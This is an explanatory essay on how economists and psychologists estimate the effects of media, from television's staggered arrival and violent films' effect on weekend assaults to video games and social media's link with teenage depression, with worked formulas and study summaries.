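Cities that got television early were larger and richer, but comparing people who grew up in the same city avoids most of this problem. The economist Steven Levitt and the journalist Stephen Dubner do this in *Unbelievable Stories About Apathy and Altruism*, a chapter of their book *SuperFreakonomics*. In a city that got television in 1954, a child born in 1950 spent four years without it, and a child born in 1955 spent none. Cities got television in different years, so if it increases crime, crime should rise at different times in different cities, and among particular age groups.

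They estimate that each extra year of television in a person's first 15 years led to 4% more arrests for property crime later in life and 2% more for violent crime. They also estimate that television added 50% to property crime and 25% to violent crime over the 1960s. The comparison measures differences between cities and age groups, so it misses any effect television had on everyone at once. The national totals therefore also assume that the effect of a few extra years holds for a whole generation.

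The property-crime result agrees with the rise in larceny that Hennigan and colleagues found. The two studies differ on violent crime, but Hennigan and colleagues looked for an immediate jump, while Levitt and Dubner looked at how children behaved later. Levitt and Dubner were puzzled that the effect was largest for exposure to television between birth and the age of four, when few children were watching violent programmes. They had no firm explanation, but two of their guesses were about what television replaced. Children who watched a lot may never have learned to entertain themselves, and parents who watched a lot may have neglected their children.

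### What television replaced

Gentzkow and Shapiro studied whether early television viewing harmed learning, using test scores from a 1965 national survey of over 300,000 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12. In a city that got television in 1948, all three grades had it throughout childhood. In a city that got it in 1954, the sixth graders had always had it, the ninth graders had it from the age of three and the twelfth graders from six. If early viewing harmed learning, the twelfth graders in the late city should have done unusually well compared with younger pupils there. Because a family's choice to buy a set might reflect how they brought up their children, the researchers relied only on differences in exposure that came from when stations opened.

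On average, an extra year of television before school raised later test scores by about 0.02 SD, which is close to zero. The estimates ruled out harm greater than about 0.03 SD a year. To support the parallel-trends assumption, the researchers showed that the timing of television's arrival was unrelated to trends in local incomes, adult schooling or school quality, after controlling for each market's population and income. They also showed that a simple correlation would have been badly misleading, because pupils who watched more television scored either significantly better or significantly worse depending on which family characteristics the researchers controlled for.

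Television's effect differed between homes. The researchers used family background to predict how much parents had read to each child. Among children at the 10th percentile of this measure, a year of television raised scores by 0.09 SD, just short of statistical significance. At the 90th percentile, the estimate was negative but indistinguishable from zero. The difference between homes was statistically significant. Television seems to have helped children whose alternatives were less stimulating than the programmes, and to have had little effect or done some harm where it replaced a parent reading to them.

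Judging television's effect on children requires knowing what they would otherwise have been doing. In 1959 researchers used children's time diaries to compare two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First graders in the town with television watched for an hour and 40 minutes a day. Compared with first graders in the other town, they spent 35 fewer minutes on radio, 33 fewer on play, 20 fewer on reading and films and 13 fewer asleep. These reductions add up to 101 minutes, almost exactly the time they spent watching.

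Voting shows the same dependence. Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used the staggered arrival of television and found that turnout fell because viewers gave up newspapers and radio, which had given them more political information. More recently, George Fenton and Felix Koenig used the rollout and found that television influenced the work decisions of people close to retirement, according to the American Economic Association's *Entertainment technology and work behavior* (2025).

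Even a violent programme can reduce harm. Lindo, Swensen and Waddell (2019) studied a reality show about cage fighting that began in 2005. They compared areas by how many people already watched its network, and found that crime, especially assault, fell more where more people did. They also checked that crime in those areas had not been following a different trend before 2005. Researchers who study violent films attribute quick falls like this to the activities that viewing replaces. That explains the fall in the first month better than its persistence for years.

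### Broadband

Broadband also reached places at different times, often for technical reasons, but studies of its effect on crime disagree. Bhuller and colleagues, in *Broadband Internet* (2011), found that internet use increased sexual offences in Norway. *The internet effects on sex crime offenses*, a study of German municipalities, found a decrease, apparently because time online replaced some offending. Differences in reporting did not explain the German result. Some offending may have moved across municipal boundaries, since earlier German estimates showed sexual offences falling in municipalities that gained access and rising in neighbouring ones.

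*Broadband Internet and Crime* (Masiero, 2023) compares US states between 2000 and 2012. The spread of broadband reduced crime, apparently because people stayed at home online, but the reduction was not significant for the more severe offences. *Unintended Consequences of Digital Infrastructure Development* (2025) applies the same method to crime rates in China under the "Broadband China" programme.

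Any such estimate depends on how complete the crime figures are. Police figures miss much online crime, so if some American offenders moved from theft to online fraud, part of the fall in recorded crime would be displacement.

When the figures cover every channel, difference-in-differences estimates new harm without data on where each case came from. It does not give the displacement share, even when applied to each channel separately, because a fall in the old channels might combine cases that moved with cases that the technology prevented. The 300 cases lost from the old channels in the invented town could be such a mix.

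## Counting what an activity replaces: violent films and video games

A violent film reduces violence on a Saturday night if its audience would otherwise have been somewhere more dangerous, such as a bar, even when the film leaves them more aggressive than a comedy would have. The net effect of an activity is its direct effect minus the effect of whatever it replaced. Laboratory experiments on violent films and games come close to measuring the direct effect, while studies of crime records measure the net effect, so the two kinds of study can find opposite effects and both be correct.

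### The net-effect formula

Dahl and DellaVigna (2009), in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, derive a formula for the effect of a film's audience on violence. They divide the population into people with a strong taste for violent films, whom they call the young, and everyone else, whom they call the old. Each person spends the evening either at a film or on some other activity. In the formula:

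- x is the young share of the film's audience.
- α_y and α_o are the violence that follows the film among young and old viewers.
- σ_y and σ_o are the violence that would have followed the activity they gave up.

A young person who chooses the film adds α_y to the night's violence and removes σ_y, a change of α_y − σ_y. An old person changes it by α_o − σ_o. Weighting these changes by each group's share of the audience gives the average change per viewer:

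β = x(α_y − σ_y) + (1 − x)(α_o − σ_o)

Suppose, with invented figures in assaults per 10,000 people a night, that 60% of a violent film's audience is young. Young viewers commit 0.5 assaults after the film but would have committed 2.5 after a night out. Old viewers commit 0.1 instead of 0.3. Then

β = 0.6 × (0.5 − 2.5) + 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −1.20 − 0.08 = −1.28.

An audience of a million would commit 34 assaults after the film, compared with 162 otherwise, so the film prevents 128.

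Now suppose that young people who see a calm film commit only 0.2 assaults afterwards, and that nothing else changes.

| Invented film | Young share of audience | Assaults by young viewers afterwards | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 60% | 0.5 | −1.28 |
| Calm, same audience | 60% | 0.2 | −1.46 |
| Calm, older audience | 20% | 0.2 | −0.62 |

If researchers assigned young people at random to the violent or the calm film in a laboratory, they would find 0.5 assaults against 0.2 and correctly conclude that violence on screen raises violence. Yet both films are far safer than the night out, so both lower the number of assaults in the town. In real cinemas the calm film would probably draw an older crowd, as in the last row. In that case the violent film prevents twice as many assaults as the calm one, even though it makes each young viewer more violent than the calm film would.

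The sign of β depends as much on σ as on the film. If the young viewers would otherwise have stayed at home and committed 0.3 assaults, β for the violent film is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = +0.04, so the film adds a little violence. If they would have gone out, as in the first example, the film would do net harm only if it raised their rate above 2.6.

People watch the violent film instead of doing something else, so the harm that would have come with the other activity doesn't happen. The film's new harm is therefore negative, meaning that total harm falls.

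### Assaults on film weekends

Dahl and DellaVigna estimated β for American cinemas from 1995 to 2004. Their violence scores came from kids-in-mind.com, where trained volunteers rate films from 0 to 10. They classed films scoring 8 or more, such as *Hannibal*, as strongly violent, and films scoring 5 to 7, such as *Spider-Man*, as mildly violent. They calculated audience size by dividing box-office takings by the average ticket price. The audience for strongly violent films ranged from almost nobody on some weekends to 12 million people on others.

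The assault data came from the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), through which police forces send the FBI the date and hour of each incident. The data covered 1,563 Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays and about 2.3 million assaults, including threats. The largest cities did not take part.

A simple comparison of film audiences and assaults gives the wrong answer because both rise in summer and on holidays. When the researchers controlled only for the year, each extra million viewers of strongly violent films went with about 3% more assaults. Extra viewers of nonviolent films also went with more assaults, which suggests a common cause. Controlling for the day of the week, the month, the exact date and holidays turned the estimate for strongly violent films negative.

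Weather could still bias the results, since rain draws people into cinemas and keeps them off the streets. The researchers controlled for temperature, wind, rain, snow and major television events. They also used an instrument, a variable that predicts attendance but has no other connection with that day's assaults. Their instrument was the same film's audience on the following weekend. Because audiences shrink fairly predictably from week to week, that figure indicates how popular the film was this weekend, and this Saturday's rain can't affect it. With the instrument, they estimated that each extra million viewers of violent films reduced that day's assaults by about 1%.

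The instrument would fail if a disturbance lasted more than a week. The researchers therefore tried another instrument, based on the film's production budget and the number of cinemas showing it, which studios and cinemas settle before anyone knows the weekend's weather. The estimates barely changed.

| Change in assaults per extra million viewers | 6 p.m. to midnight | Midnight to 6 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
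| Strongly violent films | −1.3% | −1.9% |
| Mildly violent films | −1.1% | −2.1% |
| Nonviolent films | −0.6% (not significant) | −0.6% (not significant) |

Dahl and DellaVigna found no effect on assaults in the afternoon, when few people watch violent films. They estimate that violent films prevented about 1,000 assaults on an average weekend, or 52,000 a year. They attribute roughly 1,050 prevented assaults to the opening weekend of *Hannibal*, which 10.1 million people saw. The national totals assume that the cities missing from the data respond like the others, and that people kept from one violent film would not have gone to another.

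### Who was in the cinema, and who was sober

Criminologists call it incapacitation when prison keeps offenders from committing crimes against the public. Dahl and DellaVigna call it voluntary incapacitation when people choose the activity that keeps them from offending, such as watching a film in a cinema, where almost nobody commits an assault.

They checked whether this could explain the size of the fall. A million viewers are about one in 300 Americans. If violent people went to the cinema no more than others, and the outing took up half the evening, a million viewers would reduce evening assaults by about 0.17%. To produce the actual fall of 1.3%, violent people would have to be 7.6 times as common in the audience as in the population. Household spending records show that single men under 30 were about three times as common. The rest would have to come from differences among young men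 that the records don't contain, such as temperament. That is plausible, but the 7.6 figure was calculated from the crime estimate, so it can't confirm that estimate.

The films that young men liked provide better support. Dahl and DellaVigna sorted films by the share of their raters on IMDb, an online film database, who were young men, and compared films at the same level of violence. In nine of 12 comparisons, the films more popular with young men coincided with larger falls in assaults. Among nonviolent films, the group with the most young male fans, which included comedies such as *Austin Powers in Goldmember*, coincided with a bigger fall in evening assaults than films with less appeal to young men.

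The fall in assaults is larger after midnight, when most of the audience has left the cinema. The researchers' main explanation is less drinking, since almost no American cinema served alcohol. The effect was about 1.5 times as large for assaults involving alcohol or drugs as for others. It was also two to three times as large among offenders aged 21 to 24, who can legally drink, as among those aged 17 to 20. Spending records suggested that people drank less away from home on these days, but the estimate was too imprecise to be significant. Rentals of violent films on video and DVD also went with fewer assaults, although people can drink at home, so sobriety is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Staying in may matter too.

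### Whether offenders only waited

A drop in assaults on Saturday matters little if the same people fight on Monday instead. Earlier research had found this kind of postponement, called displacement in time, after bad weather kept offenders indoors. Dahl and DellaVigna looked for extra assaults on the Monday and Tuesday after a weekend of violent films, and again one, two and three weeks later, while accounting for the films then showing. In the tests for the later weeks, only one of 18 estimates was significant, and it was a further drop. Because the data covered many places at once, they would also have included most assaults that moved from one neighbourhood to another.

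### Recovering the direct effect

After midnight, strongly violent films reduced assaults by 1.92% per million viewers, compared with 2.05% for mildly violent films. If only the audience mattered, the strongly violent films should have reduced assaults more, because they draw the most young men. Dahl and DellaVigna used this discrepancy to estimate the direct effect of violence on screen.

They assumed that nonviolent and mildly violent films have the same direct effect, so that the gap between their estimates, −0.60% and −2.05%, comes entirely from the audience. They also assumed that potential offenders choose films in the same pattern as young men do. The young male share of IMDb raters was 46% for nonviolent films and 55% for strongly violent ones. That increase was 1.718 times the increase from nonviolent to mildly violent films. If the audience were all that mattered, the change in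 assaults for strongly violent films should have been

−0.60 + 1.718 × (−2.05 + 0.60) = −3.09%.

The actual change was −1.92%. The difference, about 1.2 percentage points, is the estimate of how much strongly violent films raise violence compared with less violent films. For the evening, the same calculation gives only 0.1 points, as expected, because viewers are still in their seats.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the net effect. If violent films had no direct effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time. Dahl and DellaVigna also note that the difference could arise because a man might see a mildly violent film with his girlfriend and a very violent one with his drinking friends. But if mildly violent films also make viewers more aggressive, the method understates the direct effect of the most violent ones. The estimated direct effect is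 only about a third as large as the fall in violence from replacing a more dangerous evening.

### Why the long run stays open

Comparing one weekend with another cannot show the effect of watching violent films for years. If decades of viewing had made the whole country more violent, assaults would be higher every weekend, whatever was showing, and the controls for each year would absorb most of a slow rise.

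The tests for delayed effects don't settle this either, because they can detect only fairly large effects. Suppose that a million viewers reduce one day's assaults by 1%, but raise assaults by 0.05% on each of the next 100 days. The total increase would be 5% of a day's assaults, five times the initial fall. The margins of error on the delayed effects were about one percentage point or more in each direction, so an effect of 0.05% would have been too small to detect. These figures are invented, and nothing in the study suggests that they are right, but they show that a small lasting effect could outweigh a large brief one.

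Dahl and DellaVigna say the long-run effects could be substantial and limit their policy advice to the short run. They expect restricting violent films to raise violent crime at first, because people would turn to more dangerous activities. Some viewers would switch to milder films, which would reduce the effect, but attendance figures suggest most would not.

### Video games

Games take up more time than films, so the case for voluntary incapacitation should be stronger. Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward (2016), in *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime*, compared American crime records with sales of the 30 best-selling games from 2005 to 2011. They found no evidence that crime rose with sales of violent games, and it may have fallen.

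Their method is clearest in an earlier draft, *Understanding the Effects of Violent Video Games on Violent Crime* (2011), which covers the top 50 games from 2005 to 2008. It counts a game as intensely violent if the industry's ratings board described it that way, as the board did for 105 of 1,091 titles. Because people play a new game for weeks, the researchers added up the effects of sales over the current week and up to six earlier ones. They used review scores from the website GameSpot as an instrument for sales, because good reviews sell games but have no obvious connection with the weather or unemployment, either of which could affect both gaming and crime.

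Higher sales of both violent and nonviolent games were associated with less crime. The decrease was smaller for violent games, which Cunningham and colleagues took as a sign that violence in games makes players more violent, as laboratory studies suggest. This inference is doubtful because their estimates are for a 1% rise in sales, and intensely violent games made up only about an eighth of the weekly chart entries. A 1% rise in sales of these games therefore means far fewer extra copies than a 1% rise for nonviolent games, and should reduce crime less even if every copy had the same effect.

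The draft's text also gives effects a tenth of the size shown in its tables, so the direction of its results is more useful than their magnitude. The researchers expected crime to fall more among offenders aged 15 to 30 than among those aged 35 to 50, who play less, but total crime fell by about the same amount in both groups, which weakens the case that gaming is the cause. Only the violent share of crimes matched their expectations, changing in the younger group but not the older.

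Other studies of crime records disagree. Jiranaphawiboon, in *Does video game violence decrease violent crime?*, found fewer assaults by young men in weeks with high sales of intensely violent games between 2005 and 2014. Ward, who worked with Cunningham, found lower crime and death rates in American counties where the number of video game shops had grown. But an analysis of 24 top-selling releases between 2006 and 2011 found that crime rose by about 8% among under-17s and 2% among adults in the weeks after a game rated for adults came out. Releases suitable for everyone made no difference, and the rise disappeared in counties that ban alcohol sales. The small number of releases makes the result fragile, especially since companies release many games in autumn, when schools have just reopened. Still, the analysis uses much the same kind of data as the studies that found falls, so the direction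 of the short-run effect is less certain for games than for films.

All of these studies use totals for large areas, so they don't show who was playing. Suziedelyte (2021), in *Is it only a game?*, instead used a national survey of American families, concentrating on boys aged 8 to 18. Some boys, but not others, were interviewed a few months after the release of a popular violent game, and she treated this timing as chance after controlling for the season. Boys played 15 to 20 minutes more each weekday four to five months after a release, an increase of about a third. She suggests the delay occurs because many wait for the price to fall.

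She extends the net-effect formula to several activities at once. The net effect of an extra hour of play is its direct effect plus, for each other activity, the effect of an hour of that activity multiplied by the change in hours spent on it. Suppose an hour of play adds one point to a boy's aggression score, an hour of hanging around town adds three and an hour of homework adds none. If the extra hour of play replaces 40 minutes in town and 20 minutes of homework, the net effect is 1 − 3 × ⅔ = −1. If it replaces only homework, the net effect is +1.

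Boys did not report more violence against other people after a release, but parents in some groups reported that their sons destroyed more things. Suziedelyte takes this as a sign of a direct effect, which was outweighed for violence against people because the boys spent less time on other activities. But the boys were also spending less time away from home, so some of the damage may have moved to where parents could see it.

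### What the laboratory measures

In a typical experiment, some participants watch five to 15 minutes of violent scenes and others watch something calm, and researchers then measure aggression, usually within an hour. Dahl and DellaVigna list representative examples in an online appendix. Early studies measured how roughly children played with dolls. Later ones let participants give other people electric shocks or blasts of unpleasant noise. In four of the first five experiments on their list, the violent film doubled the rate of aggression. Most of the experiments also frustrated participants in some way, and in one, violence on screen affected only people who had first heard two minutes of loud white noise.

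A Belgian experiment came closer to ordinary life. Jacques-Philippe Leyens and his colleagues showed full-length commercial films on five consecutive days to boys in an institution for young offenders. The boys who saw violent films were more physically aggressive the same evening, but the difference was gone by noon the next day. An effect that fades within a day could still cause fights after a film, but it would not build up over the years.

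Laboratory experiments on film violence differ from cinema-going in three ways. They compare a violent film with a calm one, whereas cinema-goers choose between a film and a night out. They assign films at random, so people drawn to violence are no more likely than others to see the violent one. They also show a few minutes of selected violence without the arrests and reconciliations that surround it in a full film. Dahl and DellaVigna think laboratory results are the better guide when people meet violence unexpectedly, as in a trailer shown during a family programme, and field results are the better guide to restrictions on films that people choose to watch.

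Researchers also disagree about whether the laboratory measures count as aggression. In the most common noise test, the participant plays a reaction game against an opponent, who usually does not exist, and sets the volume and length of the blast that the loser will hear. Nobody gets hurt, the researcher has given permission and there is no risk of revenge. *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* (Elson, Mohseni and colleagues, 2014) showed that researchers turn these settings into a score in many different ways, and that the choice can change the result for the same data. A researcher who can choose the score after seeing the data has many chances to find an effect. Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman, psychologists who defend such measures, reply that people who are more aggressive outside the laboratory, such as men and people who have just been provoked, also act more aggressively in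 it. This suggests that the tests measure something real, but it does not show how much violence outside the laboratory a louder or longer blast corresponds to.

### Pooled studies of games

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have not settled the argument about violent games, although their estimates differ less than their conclusions. They usually report the correlation between violent play and aggression. A correlation of 0.1 means that people whose violent play is one standard deviation above average score, on average, 0.1 standard deviations above average on aggression.

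In *Violent Video Game Effects on Aggression, Empathy, and Prosocial Behavior in Eastern and Western Countries*, Anderson, Shibuya and colleagues (2010) combined studies with more than 130,000 participants. In the experiments they judged to be best, they found a correlation of about 0.2 between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour. Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017) reanalysed the same collection in *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior* and found signs that experiments without an effect had often gone unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated that the effect on aggressive behaviour in experiments was very small. The correlations from surveys showed little sign of the same bias, but they may arise because aggressive children choose violent games, a problem comics researchers also faced.

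Ferguson (2015) reported a correlation of 0.06 between video game play and aggression in *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?*, which covers studies of children and adolescents. Ferguson is a critic of the claim that games cause violence.

Long-term studies follow the same children over months or years, as Carl Rush had proposed for comics. Unlike experiments, they include the effects of whatever the games replaced for those children. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 of these studies, with more than 17,000 participants, in *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression over time*. Children who played more violent games were later more physically aggressive, even after adjustment for their initial aggression. With further controls, the estimate was about 0.08 SD. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support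 long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?*, obtained about 0.06 from a similar set of studies and concluded that this was too small to matter.

The main disagreement over the long-term studies is therefore whether a difference of 0.06 or 0.08 SD is a small real effect or selection that remains because researchers can't control for everything, such as the friends a child has. Mathur and VanderWeele (2019), in *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis "Wars" on Violent Video Games*, reanalysed the competing meta-analyses and concluded that they largely agree, with effects almost always above zero and almost always small.

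Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) tried to remove several sources of bias in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the results. They surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and a parent or carer of each. The teenagers named the games they had played and the carers rated the teenagers' aggressive behaviour, so no one reported on both. Official age ratings determined how violent the games were. Violent play was not significantly associated with aggression.

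With about 1,000 pairs, however, the margin of error on a correlation is roughly ±0.06. The study is strong evidence against a correlation of 0.2 in this age group, but it could easily have missed one of 0.06.

### What each side would have to show

People who think violent games make a society more violent need to show that the games directly cause more real fights or injuries than they prevent by replacing other activities, either immediately or over time. Louder noise blasts in lab experiments are not enough. Their best evidence comes from long-term studies, because an increase of 0.08 SD in physical aggression across a generation could mean many more serious cases. But that increase would have to remain after controlling for selection, and the added aggression would have to do serious damage. In 2020 the American Psychological Association accepted a small, reliable link between violent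 games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but said there was not enough evidence to link the games to violence.

Those who think that games are harmless, or even protective, have to show that the short-run fall in crime is real and that no slower harm cancels it. A statistically insignificant result is not enough, because they need estimates precise enough to rule out any effect that would matter over several years. Benjamin Engelstätter, one of Cunningham's co-authors, accepts that a slower harm is possible. In *Video Games Contribute to Crime Rate Reduction*, a press release from ZEW, the German research institute where he worked, he says that regulating violent content could reduce aggressive tendencies in the long term while raising crime in the short term.

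A staggered arrival, like television's, would be the best test for both sides, but games reached most rich countries too quickly and widely for that. Researchers could more easily ask what players would otherwise be doing, which few of these studies measure directly. Those alternatives change over time. The film study covers 1995 to 2004, when a young man who skipped the cinema might well have gone to a bar. If he would now stay at home with his phone, σ_y is much lower, and the same film or game would prevent fewer assaults than it did then.

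## Combining trends, rollouts and experiments: social media and teenage mental health

*Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) reports that the average American teenager spends nearly five hours a day on social media. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and his colleague Zachary Rausch argue that always-available social media contributed substantially to the rise in teenage depression and anxiety in the 2010s. Critics such as the psychologists Candice Odgers, Christopher Ferguson and Amy Orben think that the effect is small or absent, or that nobody yet knows how large it is. The two sides often cite the same studies, and they disagree partly because trends, surveys, rollouts and experiments each estimate a different quantity.

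### National trends

Trends are the weakest evidence about causes, but they show how much distress there is to explain. Felton dates the decline in American teenagers' mental health from about 2012, with more self-harm and reports of depression, although teenage suicide began to rise around 2008. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, report that Americans aged 18 to 24 scored 0.37 standard deviations worse in 2022 than in 2008 on a questionnaire about how often people feel nervous, hopeless or worthless. Internationally, life satisfaction among 15-year-olds also fell significantly between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data, and rose significantly only in South Korea.

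Hospital figures need more care because two changes can raise the number of recorded cases even if teenagers feel no worse. In October 2015 American hospitals switched to a new system of diagnostic codes, which changed how they recorded self-harm, and doctors were also screening more teenagers for depression. The economists Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie traced much of the rise in suicide-related visits to New Jersey hospitals to such changes. But Felton cites work by Choi and colleagues, who found a substantial rise in emergency visits for self-harm even after adjusting for coding changes. Deaths by suicide, which depend much less on screening and coding, also rose.

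In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 20.8% in 2021 to 15.4% in 2024. Teenagers did not give up social media in those years, so other influences, probably including the end of the pandemic, can change the rate by several percentage points within three years. The survey changed its methods in 2020, which makes comparisons with pre-pandemic figures unreliable. The change also makes the 0.37 SD figure less certain, because it comes from the same survey.

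A trend shows total harm but not what would have happened without social media. Smartphone use, economic conditions and pressure at school all changed as social media spread. As Felton points out, it is also unclear when the effects of something that spreads gradually should begin to appear. Centerwall's theory about television and homicide had the same weakness.

### The dispute about correlations

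Surveys can show whether teenagers who use social media more are also more depressed. An analyst must choose which survey questions measure technology use, which measure well-being and which background factors to control for. With five measures of use, eight of well-being and a choice of whether to include the controls, there are 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 defensible analyses. A researcher who runs a few and publishes one may choose the most striking, even without meaning to. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski addressed this problem in their 2019 paper *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*.

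They used specification curve analysis, which means running all the defensible analyses, or a large sample when there are too many, and examining the full spread of results. They applied it to three large surveys covering 355,358 teenagers. Technology use was associated with lower well-being, but it explained at most 0.4% of the variation between teenagers, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 (the square root of 0.004). They judged this association too small to justify a change of policy. In one survey, wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with well-being than technology use did.

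Jean Twenge, a psychologist who blames smartphones and social media for much of the decline, replied with Haidt and others that the average was small because the analysis combined social media with other digital media, girls with boys, and depression with other kinds of well-being. Critics reanalysed the same surveys and found much larger associations between girls' social media use and depression and anxiety. Haidt and Rausch make a similar point about a review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues. Its overall correlation was 0.01, but the correlations were 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety.

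Narrowing an analysis after seeing the data can bring back the problem that Orben and Przybylski set out to solve. Here the narrower question is better, because the claim was always mainly about depression and anxiety, especially in girls. The defence would be weaker if the critics had picked girls only because their results were larger.

The two sides also describe associations of similar size differently. Suppose 10% of teenagers are depressed and both social media use and depressive symptoms follow a bell curve.

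| Correlation between use and symptoms | Depressed, heaviest-using fifth | Depressed, lightest-using fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 11.5% | 8.6% | 1.3 |
| 0.13 | 13.4% | 7.0% | 1.9 |

A correlation of 0.13 between social media use and depression explains less than 2% of the variation, yet the heaviest users are almost twice as likely to be depressed as the lightest. Haidt and Rausch prefer to compare the heaviest and lightest users. They cite a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds in which those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows what would happen if the heavy users cut back.

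Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, says that time on social media barely predicts mental health once researchers control for factors such as neuroticism, family and school. Some of those controls may hide part of a real effect, as controlling for family breakdown may have done in the television studies. For example, social media might itself increase neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions. But without that control, social media could look more harmful than it is, because anxious teenagers may use it more.

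Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment on adult social media users and also calculated what ordinary surveys of the same people would have shown. The survey estimates were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign, even when the researchers followed the same people over time. This is a good reason to doubt the size of the correlations that either side quotes, though the study did not include teenagers.

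Studies that follow teenagers over time can at least show whether social media use or symptoms came first. In a 2024 *Nature* review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, Odgers wrote that such studies suggest that young people who already have problems use the platforms more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that this is not the only pattern in the three studies she cited. They point to a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted later symptoms. The newest evidence partly supports both sides. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) describes a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents in which compulsive use and depressive symptoms appeared to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls. The study found no such cycle for anxiety. But compulsive use is a different measure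 from time spent, for which *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?* (Cotton and Gleeson, 2026) finds only a weak link.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then admitted other colleges in stages. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this rollout to study students' mental health, with the same difference-in-differences method that economists had applied to television. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change at colleges still waiting for it. After Facebook arrived, students' scores on an index of mental health fell by 0.085 standard deviations relative to scores at the waiting colleges. Students also reported more often that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The evidence on mechanisms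 suggests that Facebook led students to compare themselves unfavourably with other students.

Comparing colleges that got Facebook earlier with those that got it later gives an estimate of its effect on a whole campus, including any effect on students who never joined. The comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Facebook, students' mental health would have changed similarly at both groups of colleges. This may not hold because Facebook opened first at selective colleges, where mental health may already have been changing differently.

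It is hard to know how far the result applies to teenagers now. Allcott and colleagues note that Facebook had no news feed during the rollout and that its user base was less than a hundredth of its current size. Today's platforms may do more harm because they are better at holding attention. Or they may do less, because part of the effect on students in 2004 may have come from novelty.

Broadband rollouts are less direct evidence about social media because they measure the effect of fast internet as a whole, including games, pornography and online work. Haidt and Rausch cite studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, all of which found that faster internet worsened mental health, with the greatest harm among young people and among women and girls. In the one contrary study they found, which covers the United States from 2000 to 2008, broadband improved health and reduced suicides.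 The researchers attributed this mainly to better local job markets.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments are the two that Allcott and colleagues ran before the 2020 American presidential election, one with 19,857 Facebook users and the other with 15,585 Instagram users. All were adults who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day. Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research, but the outside academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text.

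The researchers chose 27% of participants at random and offered them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Asking both groups to quit made it less likely that the request itself would cause a difference in their answers. After the election, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into one index.

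On a typical day in the last five weeks, 15–20% of the group paid to stay off the platform still used it, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers adjusted for this to estimate the effect of staying off entirely.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the combined index | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| p-value, taken alone | below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Value after adjusting for the other outcomes | 0.002 | 0.139 |
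| Median user's new percentile | 52.4 | 51.6 |

The doubt about Instagram comes from the adjustment. The researchers had planned to test 61 outcomes, most of them political. If quitting affected none of them, about three would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The adjusted value estimates the share of false alarms among results at least as strong as this one. For Instagram it was about 14%, well above the 5% limit the researchers had set in advance. A reader interested only in mood from the start could reasonably use the unadjusted figure. The result is best treated as suggestive.

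The gain from leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the differences between the age and sex groups could have arisen by chance (p = 0.062). For Facebook, the gain was larger among people over 35. Neither experiment included anyone under 18.

In Reason (2025), Ferguson objected that the three questions were not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety, and that little can be learned about ordinary use from the weeks before an election. The researchers found no sign that election content explained the gains, since the effects were not significantly larger among politically engaged people. Ferguson also quotes the researchers' warning against generalising, since fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study. They weighted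 the sample to resemble ordinary users, but weighting can't correct for differences they did not measure. Ferguson's claim that the study offers no reliable evidence that cutting social media time improves mental health is too strong for the Facebook result. But he is right in a sense he may not have intended, because the experiments hardly cut social media time at all.

### Where the freed time went

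About a quarter of the participants let the researchers track their phone use. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes, so around three-quarters of the freed time went to other apps. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, and their total app time did not measurably change.

In an earlier trial, by contrast, people paid to leave Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections reported spending more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*). That finding relied on participants' own reports, whereas the 2020 experiments measured phone use directly.

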